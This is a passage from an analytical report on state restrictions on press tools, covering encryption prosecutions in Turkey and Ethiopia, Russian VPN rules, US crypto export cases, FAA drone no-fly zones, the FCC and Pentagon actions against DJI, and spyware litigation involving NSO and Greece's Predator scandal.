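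In Turkey, few of the people convicted have benefited from these rulings. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya, but in September 2024 it convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2026, Samanyolu Haber's *AYM, AİHM kararını yok saydı* (2026) reported that the Turkish Constitutional Court had rejected a complaint from another convicted man, who denied using ByLock, finding the lower courts' reading of the law foreseeable. The outlet is sympathetic to the Gülen movement, but its account fits with Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026). In that report, from late September, an independent member of parliament was still calling for a law to allow retrials and urging the Constitutional Court to reconsider.

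Turkey's Constitutional Court was more receptive in a free-expression case reported in bianet's *AYM* (2026) that November. It ruled that refusing a retrial after a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights was itself a new violation. ByLock defendants could try to rely on the same principle.

### Reporters and bloggers under suspicion

Turkish officials had linked encryption to terrorism before ByLock became known. In August 2015, police in the south-eastern city of Diyarbakır detained two British journalists from VICE News, Jake Hanrahan and Philip Pendlebury, and their Iraqi colleague Mohammed Ismael Rasool. They had been filming clashes between the police and young Kurdish militants. A court charged them with assisting a terrorist organisation. VICE called the charge baseless. An unnamed Turkish official told Al Jazeera that the main issue was an encryption system on Rasool's computer,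 which the official said Islamic State militants also used.

The two Britons were free within about a week, while Rasool stayed in prison until January 2016. Only one anonymous official gave encryption as the reason, so the evidence is much thinner than it is for ByLock. If the official was right, the inference from encryption was also worse than the one from ByLock, because reporters who cover armed groups have an obvious professional reason to encrypt their files. A source may go to prison if the police can read them.

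In April 2014 the Ethiopian authorities arrested six members of Zone 9, a group of bloggers who wrote about politics and human rights, and three other journalists. Prosecutors charged them under a 2009 anti-terrorism law, accusing them of working with banned opposition groups. To support the charges, prosecutors alleged, among other things, that they had received training in digital security, including through Security in a Box, a publicly available guide that two non-profit organisations had written for activists.

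Ethiopia faced armed opposition groups, and a group planning violence might well study encryption, but so might a blogger who expects the police to read his email. The authorities dropped the charges against five of the detainees in July 2015. In October a court acquitted the other four of terrorism, though one still faced a charge of incitement. The acquittals suggest that judges can stop this kind of case, but by then the four had spent about 18 months in custody, unable to work.

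### Russia's rules on VPNs and messaging apps

A Russian law in force since November 2017 requires virtual private network (VPN) services to block the sites on the state's blacklist. A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through another computer, often abroad, so that the user can reach websites blocked at home. The law exempts companies that run a VPN for a fixed group of their own users. This exemption has an ordinary business purpose, since firms need secure links between offices. The law also exempts state bodies, which is a self-exemption in the sense used earlier.

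The law became more important to journalism in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the authorities blocked many independent and foreign news sites. Readers in Russia then needed a VPN or similar tool to open them. In March 2024 the government also banned publishing advice on how to get around the blocks.

Further rules took effect in September 2025. Anyone who deliberately searches for material on the official list of extremist works, with or without a VPN, risks a fine of 3,000 to 5,000 roubles. Advertising VPN services carries much larger fines, and a judge may give a heavier sentence for a crime committed using a VPN. The rules did not make using a VPN an offence in itself, but they make users more cautious because the list has thousands of entries and few people know what is on it.

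The Russian authorities have also restricted private messaging. They blocked Signal in August 2024, limited calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later, and moved to block WhatsApp entirely in February 2026. They have also required sellers to preinstall Max, a messenger the state promotes, on new phones. Officials say that fraudsters and saboteurs use the foreign apps. Both do use messaging apps, and phone fraud is a serious problem in Russia, but fraud does not explain why a VPN must block a newspaper. The main effect on journalists is to cut them off from readers and sources. The state can do this without prosecuting them, so they have no chance to win an acquittal in court.

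### American export licences for cryptography

The United States once classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The security argument was that American intelligence agencies read foreign communications, and strong encryption abroad would make that harder. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

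Zimmermann spent three years under threat of prosecution for publishing encryption software. There is little sign that investigators chose him for his politics, although his politics made him a plausible target. His program was the best-known strong encryption to have left the country, which is enough to explain their interest.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised and its source code (the form of a program that people write and read). The department said he did. He sued in 1995, and a federal district judge ruled in his favour. During the case, the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules but kept the licence requirement.

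In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence rule restricted speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. The rules also lacked the procedural safeguards that American courts require when the state licenses speech. The panel therefore struck down the rule's application to such code as a prior restraint.

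The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something, and that its occasional use in academic discussion did not turn an export rule into censorship. This objection has some force, because the same text can teach a reader how a cipher works and, after routine conversion, run the cipher on a computer. The majority partly accepted the objection, declining to hold that all software is expressive.

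The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* panel's decision in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules, allowing people to publish encryption source code online if they notified the authorities. The larger group never decided the case, and a district court dismissed what remained of it in 2003. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were a prior restraint. A lawyer challenging a licence requirement for published code today can cite the *Bernstein* panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

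## Who has gained and lost from drone bans?

Reporters film from the air to see what police keep them away from on the ground. Until the mid-2010s, this usually required a helicopter. Few newsrooms could afford one, and several journalists died in them. A drone is much cheaper and has no one aboard.

Governments have good reasons to restrict drones. Careless pilots fly them near aircraft, smugglers use them to drop drugs into prisons, and a foreign intelligence service might want a drone's footage of a power station. Journalists and the Chinese manufacturer DJI complain most about the resulting rules. Journalists accuse officials of closing airspace when there is something embarrassing to film, and DJI accuses the US government of shutting it out of the market without examining its drones.

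### No-fly zones over protests

The no-fly zone that kept news helicopters away from the Ferguson protests in 2014 lasted 12 days. The best evidence of its purpose is in the Associated Press' *Transcripts of FAA phone conversations about Ferguson no-fly order*. An FAA manager in Kansas City told a colleague that the police commander had asked for a ceiling of 8,000 feet and that he had persuaded the commander to accept 5,000. He said the police had "finally admitted it really was to keep the media out", though they were also a little concerned about what else might happen. He also said that such zones normally extend a mile and reach up to 1,000 feet "to keep media out".

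The first version of the notice also blocked airliners from landing at St. Louis, so the managers had to exempt them. The FAA had no category that admitted everybody except the media. One manager suggested exempting any aircraft in contact with air traffic control. That would have let airliners land, but news helicopters also talk to controllers and would have claimed the exemption. The Kansas City manager therefore chose to exempt aircraft landing at or leaving the airport, which kept the press out. The police did not object to airliners crossing the zone, which suggests that gunfire may not have been their main worry.

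The police have stood by their account of gunfire, and told the Los Angeles Times that people on the ground had also pointed a laser at the helicopter and that the pilots had asked for the closure. But the Associated Press found that the helicopter was undamaged and that the police could not produce an incident report. The recordings begin the morning after the first closure, so they do not include the original request. The admission about the media is an FAA manager's account of what the police had told him. On tape, a police captain who wanted the zone extended spoke of tear gas and of shots fired into the air the night before. The recordings are therefore strong evidence of why officials worded the revised notice as they did, but weaker evidence of why the police first asked for a closure.

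The FAA's administrator, Michael Huerta, maintained that the agency had never banned the media. He was technically right, because accredited reporters could enter this type of zone after filing a flight plan. But the notice mentioned only police operations and airport traffic, and nobody told the television stations about the exception for reporters. One station considered going to court but instead filmed from above 3,000 feet. An FAA official said on tape that the milder restriction often kept the press out anyway, because reporters "don't understand the difference".

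Journalists had similar trouble in autumn 2016, when thousands of people gathered near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota to oppose an oil pipeline. The local sheriff's office complained that drones were flying dangerously close to its helicopter. In *FAA Helps Police Suppress Reporting From Dakota Pipeline Protests*, Eidelman (2016) counts three no-fly zones that kept civilian aircraft away for more than 30 days between late October and mid-December. One was in force on 27 October, when the police used weapons and military equipment against protesters. The area was rural, so a reporter on foot could not easily see the same events.

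The FAA again pointed to special provisions for the media. According to Eidelman, the notices did not explain how to apply, and the agency at first refused every applicant, including an indigenous videographer. It eventually granted a short exemption to one photographer, who was neither local nor indigenous. Eidelman is a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had complained to the FAA days before she wrote, and she has no evidence of officials' intentions comparable to the Ferguson recordings. One approval after several refusals might reflect favouritism or calmer conditions by December. The approval also suggests that the FAA could have let some journalists fly safely if it had set up a way to apply.

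### The moving no-fly zones of 2026

On 16 January 2026 the FAA banned drones across the United States from flying within 3,000 feet horizontally, or 1,000 feet vertically, of the Department of Homeland Security's facilities and "mobile assets". The department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose agents were then making mass arrests in Minneapolis and other cities. The ban was to last until October 2027. Violators risked criminal charges, civil penalties and the loss of their pilot's certificate, and federal agents could shoot down their drones.

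A circle with a radius of 3,000 feet covers about one square mile, so each Homeland Security car closed about a square mile of airspace wherever it went. Minneapolis covers less than 60 square miles, so forty well-spaced cars would have closed most of the city's airspace.

Pilots could not tell where these circles were. ICE agents often drove unmarked rental cars, as Tobin and Parsons (2026) pointed out in *NOTAM No. 6/4375, Restriction of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) operations*, a letter of protest on behalf of more than 20 news organisations and non-profits. An ICE spokesperson had said that the cars need not display number plates if plates would interfere with the agents' work. Even a photographer who checked every car before take-off would have broken the rule if an agent then drove up the next street. Under the notice, pilots with an important public reason to fly were supposed to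 coordinate with the relevant agency in advance, but Tobin and Parsons phoned and emailed the FAA several times and found no one to coordinate with.

Clearer wording would not have helped much, because most pilots can understand a distance of 3,000 feet but could not know where the cars were. Homeland Security did know, so it could prove a violation that the pilot had no way to avoid. Turkish prosecutors had a similar advantage in the ByLock cases.

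In a declaration to the court, an FAA official defended the notice as a safety measure, meant to protect the flying public by warning drone pilots to stay away from these vehicles. He also mentioned a presidential order on drones, which describes drug cartels using them to watch law enforcement. Both concerns are reasonable in principle. Somebody could use a drone to warn the target of a raid or fly one at an officer, and a pilot would want to know if agents might shoot at his aircraft. The FAA already had notices about military and Energy Department vehicles.

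The safety explanation fits the January notice badly, as the *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation*, filed with press groups in September 2026, argues. Under the previous notice, only the military could bring down a drone, and only if it posed a credible threat. The January notice let more officials do so without having to judge that the drone was dangerous. This made pilots less safe. Rules already required pilots to keep their drones in sight, stay low and avoid recklessness, with penalties of up to $20,000 for deliberately or recklessly interfering with government activities. The FAA did not explain why these rules had failed. Its entire record was the notice and one two-day email thread.

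The ACLU bases its claim of a hidden motive on timing and on what other officials said. In July 2025 the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, described filming ICE agents as violence. In October, at her department's request, the FAA banned drone flights within 15 nautical miles of downtown Chicago, an area about 25 times the size of the Ferguson zone. Agents shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January, and bystanders' videos of her death fuelled protests. On 15 January the president's border adviser, Tom Homan, threatened to put people who filmed agents into a database, and the FAA issued its notice the next day.

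The sequence is suspicious, but neither Noem nor Homan ran the FAA. In its declaration, the agency attributes the notice to conversations with "the leadership team" but does not describe those conversations. If they are ever disclosed, they might settle the question of motive, as the recordings did for part of the Ferguson case.

### Rob Levine's lawsuit

Rob Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist who had used drones to cover protests, stopped flying them because of the notice, then challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. His lawyers describe the case in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Journalist’s lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles* (2026). In April they asked the court for interim relief, arguing that pilots had no way to find out where the vehicles were. Within about a week, on 15 April, the FAA replaced the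 notice with an advisory.

The new advisory asks drone pilots to keep away from Homeland Security vehicles but sets no penalty for flying near them, so Levine may film an ICE operation from the air if he follows the ordinary flight rules. Homeland Security still has separate legal powers to disable drones that it considers a threat to its people or facilities. According to the ACLU, the FAA could also penalise pilots for flights made between January and April, and could bring back the old notice without consulting anybody.

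For these reasons Levine wants the court to rule the January notice unlawful. The judges had not scheduled a hearing when the ACLU filed its brief on 4 September. The case was still pending on 21 September, when *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (Cope, 2026) set out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had joined the brief.

The ACLU makes two arguments against the notice. If the FAA meant to stop people from filming immigration agents, the notice must pass strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. If the purpose was safety, a milder test still requires the government to restrict expression no more than necessary. The second argument looks easier because the judges wouldn't have to decide what anyone intended, and the FAA has conceded that the April advisory serves its purpose better. Both arguments depend on a flight restriction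 being able to raise a free-speech question, and a court in the South has taken a different view on that.

### The Texas drone-photography law

In 2013 Texas made it an offence to use a drone to photograph people or private property with the intent to conduct surveillance. Legislators were responding to a real worry, since a drone can see into a walled garden that passers-by cannot. But drones had also begun to expose wrongdoing. In 2012 a hobbyist's aerial photographs revealed pig blood running from a Dallas meatpacking plant into a creek. Texas later barred low flights over prisons, refineries, large sports venues and big animal feedlots. The danger at a prison is obvious, but at a feedlot a camera drone seems to threaten little except the owner's reputation.

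The law had a long list of exemptions. Professors, land surveyors, insurers, estate agents, utilities and the police could all take drone pictures for specified purposes, and anyone could photograph public land and the people on it. Journalists had no exemption of their own, so a university researcher could lawfully photograph a flooded chemical plant while a reporter flying the same drone along the same path risked prosecution. The law applied only to unmanned aircraft, so it was much less of a burden for a television network that could afford to hire a helicopter than for a freelancer.

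The National Press Photographers Association, a Texas press group and a reporter challenged the law in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*. A federal district judge ruled for them in 2022, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling. The appeals judges thought the photography rules affected speech but were justified to protect privacy. They held that the no-fly rules raised no free-speech question, because flying a drone is not in itself expressive. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in October 2024.

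The photographers' association also joined the brief for Levine, where it argues that the Fifth Circuit got this wrong. The ACLU's brief cites Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions that apply free-speech scrutiny to any rule that disproportionately burdens expression, even a rule about conduct. This seems the better view, because otherwise a government could stop all aerial journalism by regulating the aircraft without mentioning the camera. But a pilot with a recognised free-speech interest can still lose. The Sixth Circuit accepted that gathering information by drone can be protected, yet it upheld Michigan's ban on using drones to find game that hunters have shot. Law360's *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions* reports that the Supreme Court let that ruling stand as well.

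The Texas exemptions are evidence of whose interests the legislature had in mind, but they do not prove that it meant to hurt the press, because the exempt groups may have lobbied harder.

### How the United States shut out foreign drones

Drone bans have also changed the market. DJI, based in Shenzhen, accounts for about 90 percent of world sales to consumers and nearly 70 percent of the market overall, according to congressional testimony from 2025.

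The US government restricted DJI in stages. In October 2022 the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies, which eventually barred it from contracts with the Defense and Homeland Security departments but left other customers free to buy from it. In December 2024 Congress gave the national security agencies a year to decide whether DJI's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If none of them decided in time, the equipment would go anyway on the Covered List, which names equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may not approve for sale. The FCC has authority over drones because they transmit by radio.

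On 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, an FCC bureau listed the equipment of two Chinese manufacturers, DJI and Autel, along with all other foreign-made drones and their critical components. New drones from France or Japan were now treated the same as those from China. The National Law Review's *DJI vs. the FCC* (2026) reports that DJI had argued the FCC had never before listed an "entire category of products".

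Owners could keep flying their drones, and shops could generally keep selling models that the FCC had already approved. But the FCC cancelled some very recent approvals of DJI and Autel products. It did not announce which devices were affected, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley. The FCC also exempted drones with enough American content to count as "domestic end products", and in July 2026 it extended this exemption to January 2028. Foreign manufacturers can apply for individual approvals, but Commercial UAV News notes that DJI does not qualify for the exemptions announced so far.

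The FCC has since proposed to go further. *Rupprecht Law* (2026), a lawyer's summary in sUAS News, describes a July plan to stop imports and marketing of already approved equipment from nine companies, though people could keep using what they had bought. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) describes a proposal that would cover approved DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying systems. Firefighters use thermal cameras to find people in smoke, and farmers use drones to spray crops. TechRadar's *The FCC's drone ban brands ordinary consumer tech as 'military-grade'* reports that 98.6 percent of those who responded to the proposal opposed it. This doesn't measure public opinion, because people who depend on a product are more likely to write in than people who fear it, but it does show that many users expected to lose.

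### The security case and DJI's answer

American officials fear that China could use DJI's drones to spy on sites such as power stations. Drone manufacturers usually write and update their drones' software, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Brian Harrell, a former Homeland Security official, calls the risk of data theft real, especially for operators of critical infrastructure (Gates, *Legal Report*). US cybersecurity officials and the FBI issued similar warnings to industry in 2024. Even if the government has not caught DJI spying, it is reasonable to close a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, particularly when one foreign company supplies most of the market.

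The argument doesn't explain why the FCC listed drones from allied countries. The Commercial Drone Alliance, an American industry group, was surprised that the FCC had not limited the ban to certain drones from foreign adversaries, and warned that cutting off parts from allies could weaken US security. The FCC's second reason, to strengthen American drone manufacturing, does explain why the ban is so broad. But that is industrial policy, and the law on the Covered List requires a finding of unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.

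DJI objects mainly that nobody looked at its products. In *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the company says it wrote to five senior officials in March 2025 to invite an investigation and got no answer. The FCC relied on an assessment by a group of government agencies, dated the day before the listing. DJI says this assessment did not mention the company or analyse any of its drones. DJI's *Petition for Review* (2026), filed in February with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. DJI says it was denied due process because it never had a chance to see the concerns about it and respond.

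That complaint has some merit, even though Congress had arranged for DJI's listing in any case. A rule that punishes a company because officials missed a deadline gives those officials no reason to examine the evidence. Still, the government may have reasons it cannot publish. The Pentagon has cited security risks and classified information in opposing DJI's petition, according to the trade publication DroneLife.

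No court had overturned the FCC's listing by August 2026, and the parties have so far argued over whether a court may hear the case yet. In March the FCC (2026) asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss the case because a staff bureau had made the decision and the full commission had not reviewed it. DJI had already asked the agency to reconsider, but the FCC has no deadline for answering. DJI replied that, if the FCC's argument is right, the agency could avoid court review indefinitely by never ruling on the request. In April DJI suggested that the court pause the case for six months instead of dismissing it.

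DJI has got further with its challenge to the Pentagon list. On 14 August 2026 a panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected three of its arguments and accepted the fourth. Garcia (2026) wrote the opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. DJI argued that the Pentagon had denied it due process by giving it no warning. The judges answered that a damaging label triggers this protection only if it broadly shuts a company out of its business, and DJI still led the world market after years on the list. A small firm that depended on government contracts might have won on this point, as a dairy company once did.

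DJI also alleged unequal treatment. The Pentagon had cited as evidence against DJI that a Chinese planning agency recognised it as a technology centre, a status it shared with more than 1,600 others. DJI claimed that these included Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which the Pentagon had not listed. The court replied that the Pentagon had never considered those companies and did not have to search the world for similar cases before acting on one. This makes selective treatment hard to challenge, because an agency can avoid inconsistency by examining only the company it wants to list.

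DJI's successful argument was about secrecy. The Pentagon had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it blacked out its entire explanation in the public version of its report. The lower court relied instead on evidence from elsewhere in the file. The D.C. Circuit ruled that judges may not supply an agency's reasons on its behalf, and sent the question back so that the lower court could read the classified version. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, and the Pentagon relisted it in June with additional reasons. The decision does not affect the FCC's restrictions (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*).

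Judges sometimes block the Pentagon from listing companies. Earlier that August, another judge temporarily barred it from listing the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec, finding that the department lacked evidence (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*).

### Which American firms benefit, and did they seek the ban?

DJI expects the FCC's action to cost it about $1.5 billion in 2026. It attributes $700 million to the 14 products whose approvals the FCC cancelled, and $860 million to 25 new models that it cannot launch in the United States. These are a litigant's own estimates. American firms will not capture all of those sales, because some customers will keep their old drones or do without. DJI's customers, who include police forces, fire departments and energy companies, also lose. Photographers who cannot buy the latest models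 may have to pay more or use less capable drones. A ban that officials adopted for security reasons could therefore unintentionally reduce aerial journalism.

For American manufacturers, a ban on DJI, the market leader, is an extreme form of raising a rival's costs. The largest is Skydio, a Californian company that sells to police forces, utilities and armed forces. It spent more than half a million dollars on lobbying in 2022 and 2023, according to PetaPixel's *China Sanctions Skydio, the Largest US-Based Drone Maker*. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, denied using that influence to get DJI's drones banned. We can't tell from the spending whether he is right, because companies also lobby over government contracts and flight rules. TechRadar reports that Skydio did not fully endorse the FCC's latest proposal, which is weak evidence in his favour.

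Other American firms also wanted a different policy from the FCC's. Lisa Ellman, executive director of the Commercial Drone Alliance, said in November 2025 that her members wanted to stop using Chinese parts but needed time, and were asking Congress for tax incentives. A month later the FCC listed foreign components along with foreign drones. That may hurt companies that assemble drones in America from imported parts and help those that make parts there.

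Unusual Machines, a Florida company, makes drone parts in America. Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, joined its advisory board in November 2024 and owns shares in it. He and his brother Eric also have stakes in Powerus, a newer drone company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon. A spokesman for Trump Jr. has denied that he approaches the government on behalf of companies he invests in.

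The president's sons therefore own parts of companies that can profit from his administration's decision. This is a conflict of interest whether or not it influenced anyone. It does not explain the restrictions on DJI well, because the Pentagon listed the company in 2022 and Congress passed its law in December 2024, both under President Biden. The family's investments could more plausibly have influenced the decision to extend the restrictions to all foreign drones and parts, which the 2024 law did not require, but no public evidence shows that they did. The FCC openly wanted to help American manufacturers, so one would expect those manufacturers to profit even if everyone involved was honest.

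The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires evidence of intent and influence as well as profit. Messages between a company and the officials who drafted the listing could complete it, as could a draft exemption written to fit one firm. The listing is also not a reversal in the strict sense, because the Covered List exists to keep out suspect equipment, and American drone makers were never its target. If the FCC applied the list to suppliers from allied countries mainly to help domestic firms, it extended a security rule to serve a commercial purpose.

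### China's sanctions on Skydio

American drone makers have also been targeted. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, which made its drones in the United States but bought its batteries from China. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, Bry, the chief executive, told customers that he would have to ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers to be ready until the following spring. Skydio extended the software licences and warranties of customers who received incomplete kits.

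China's stated reason was that Skydio had sold drones to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Bry replied that Skydio's only customer there was the National Fire Agency. He thought China's real aim was to eliminate the leading American drone company and make the world more dependent on Chinese suppliers. He also believed Chinese firms were rapidly losing market share to Skydio and its Western peers. That seems to conflict with DJI's 90 percent share of the consumer market, though Skydio does not sell to consumers.

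If Bry is right, China used its control over exports to help DJI against a competitor. His account fits the circumstances, because American legislators were then considering a ban on DJI and Skydio was DJI's most prominent American rival. But China has repeatedly sanctioned American companies for selling equipment to Taiwan, including arms manufacturers that do not compete with DJI, so the stated reason is enough to explain what happened. Bry also had an interest in presenting his company's supply problem as an attack on its customers and on the country. The link to the DJI dispute remains an inference. It would be much stronger if Chinese officials had offered to restore the battery supply in return for better treatment of DJI, but Bry mentions no such offer.

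Whatever China's motive, the shortage strengthened the American argument against depending on Chinese suppliers. Some of the batteries Skydio could not deliver were meant for fire and police departments. If the Chinese government controlled the supply of drones to most American emergency services, it could do far more damage by withholding parts or software updates. That is a good reason to develop other suppliers, including those in the allied countries whose drones and components the FCC put on its list a year later.

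## Do spyware controls restrain the governments that buy spyware?

Drone rules mostly bind people outside government, but spyware companies sell mainly to governments, including some that license spyware exports or forbid its private use. Feldstein and Kot, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from private firms between 2011 and 2023, and classed 44 of them as autocracies.

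Commercial spyware such as Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone to copy messages, track the owner's location and switch on the microphone. Pegasus can sometimes get in through a call or message that the phone processes automatically, without the owner clicking on anything. Encrypting messages doesn't protect them, because the program reads them on the phone itself.

Police want spyware because, even with a warrant, they may be unable to read a kidnapper's messages in transit, and breaking into the phone may be the only way to get them. But a reporter's phone is just as easy to break into, and it contains the names of her sources. A ministry that restricts spyware is therefore often regulating its own police, an ally's police or an exporter whose sales it wants.

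### Israel's export licences

NSO needs permission from Israel's defence ministry to sell its Pegasus spyware abroad. After a year of interviews in a dozen countries, the New York Times reported in January 2022 that Israeli leaders had used these permissions to gain diplomatic support. Panama acquired Pegasus in 2012, and that November it was one of nine states to vote against upgrading the Palestinians' status at the United Nations. In 2020 the ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence because of abuses. According to the Times, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, and Saudi Arabia got its licence back. Netanyahu's spokesman said it was a lie that Netanyahu had offered spyware in return for political favours.

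Panama's vote is weak evidence of a bargain. Its president was already friendly to Israel, and a friendly government is more likely both to vote with Israel and to get a licence. The Saudi episode is better evidence because the ministry had already refused a licence on the merits. But the account relies heavily on unnamed officials.

Israel's export law allows officials to consider foreign relations, so what the Times reported was not selective enforcement, even if it was all accurate. Such a law gives a Saudi dissident little protection, because officials can lawfully approve a sale to Saudi Arabia for its diplomatic benefit to Israel. They can also use this discretion to deny spyware to a government with a good case for it. Israel reportedly refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus because it feared angering Russia.

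### NSO's claim to share its customers' immunity

In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO in California, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers that spring to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that helped WhatsApp investigate, identified more than 100 of the targets as journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society.

NSO answered that, as a contractor for foreign governments, it should have the same immunity from lawsuits that American courts give foreign officials who carry out state business. The argument has some logic, because suing a contractor can expose a state's secrets almost as well as suing the state.

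The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim of immunity in November 2021. The judges held that only the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 can give an organisation this immunity. The Act protects foreign states and their agencies, including companies that a state mostly owns. NSO was a private company that did not claim to be any of these, and working for a government did not make it part of one. The Supreme Court asked the US government for its opinion. The government's lawyers advised against taking NSO's appeal and pointed out that no foreign state had supported the company's claim. A state that did so would have had to admit to being a customer. The Supreme Court declined the case in January 2023.

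NSO also cited Israeli export rules as a reason to withhold evidence, and offered to show some of its code only to an Israeli citizen in Israel. In 2024 the Guardian and its partners reported, based on leaked files, that Israeli officials had seized documents at NSO's offices in 2020 to keep them out of the American case. Export controls helped NSO delay the case, but in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton penalised the company for failing to hand over evidence and found it liable for hacking and breach of contract.

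In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Hamilton ruled the punitive award excessive and reduced it to about $4 million, Kovacs (2025) reported in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users.

WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026, alleging that NSO had broken this order. Its only witness, an investigator at its parent company Meta, had found 23 new accounts that behaved like earlier NSO test accounts. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Hamilton rejected the attempt on 16 October. WhatsApp would not explain exactly how it had recognised the accounts, because spyware makers could use the explanation to evade detection. Hamilton said the company had taken "a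 calculated risk" by limiting its evidence and had not proved a violation.

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital-rights group, warned that requiring such disclosure would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable, and Apple had already dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 to avoid exposing security information. But Turkish courts convicted ByLock users on data that the defence could not examine, and a court that wants to avoid that mistake has to be strict about evidence from sympathetic accusers too. A judge could partly meet both concerns by letting an independent expert examine the detection methods in confidence.

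Individual victims have had less success than WhatsApp. Journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal district over Pegasus attacks on their phones. The court dismissed their case for the second time on 30 September 2026, and they plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

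### Greece bans spyware, except for the state

In March 2022 the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered that someone had infected his phone with Predator, spyware from the company Intellexa. Greece's National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also wiretapped him. Four months later the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis learned that Predator had targeted him too. According to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026), the government has consistently denied buying or using Predator. It did admit to wiretaps, and the prime minister apologised for them but maintained that they were legal. The head of EYP and the prime minister's aide who supervised the service both lost their posts.

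That December parliament passed Law 5002 by 156 votes to 142, while the opposition accused the government of a cover-up, according to SecurityWeek's *As Wiretap Claims Rattle Government, Greece Bans Spyware*. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, summarises the law's criminal penalties in its *Report on a rule of law and human rights compliant regulation*. Anyone who makes or trades in spyware faces two to five years in prison, and anyone who illegally monitors private data faces up to ten. Article 13 exempts state agencies from the ban, on terms that a presidential decree is supposed to set.

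This self-exemption is not necessarily an abuse, since a state that fights terrorists may need a tool that it denies to private detectives. But the government did not settle the terms. The Venice Commission found no sign that it had issued the decree, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, complained that officials were drafting it late and behind closed doors. Without the decree, nobody outside the government could know which data the agencies might collect with spyware, or under what safeguards.

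The law's rules for ordinary wiretaps suggest how much protection a reporter could expect. A prosecutor assigned full-time to EYP approves each national-security wiretap, and a second, senior prosecutor confirms it. If the target is a politician, EYP must first get the speaker of parliament's approval. Journalists have no such protection. Someone who suspects they were wiretapped must wait until three years after the wiretap ended to ask about it. A committee of three, including the two prosecutors who approve wiretaps, then decides whether to answer. If it agrees, it reveals only the dates of the wiretap, not the reasons for it.

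On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four private individuals over the Predator spyware operation. They were Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the former Intellexa manager Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly procured the spyware. All four deny the charges. The judge sentenced each to more than 126 years, but the law capped this at eight because the offences were misdemeanours. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) calls the ruling an important step but notes that nobody has been prosecuted for ordering the surveillance. Supreme Court prosecutors had cleared state officials in 2024.

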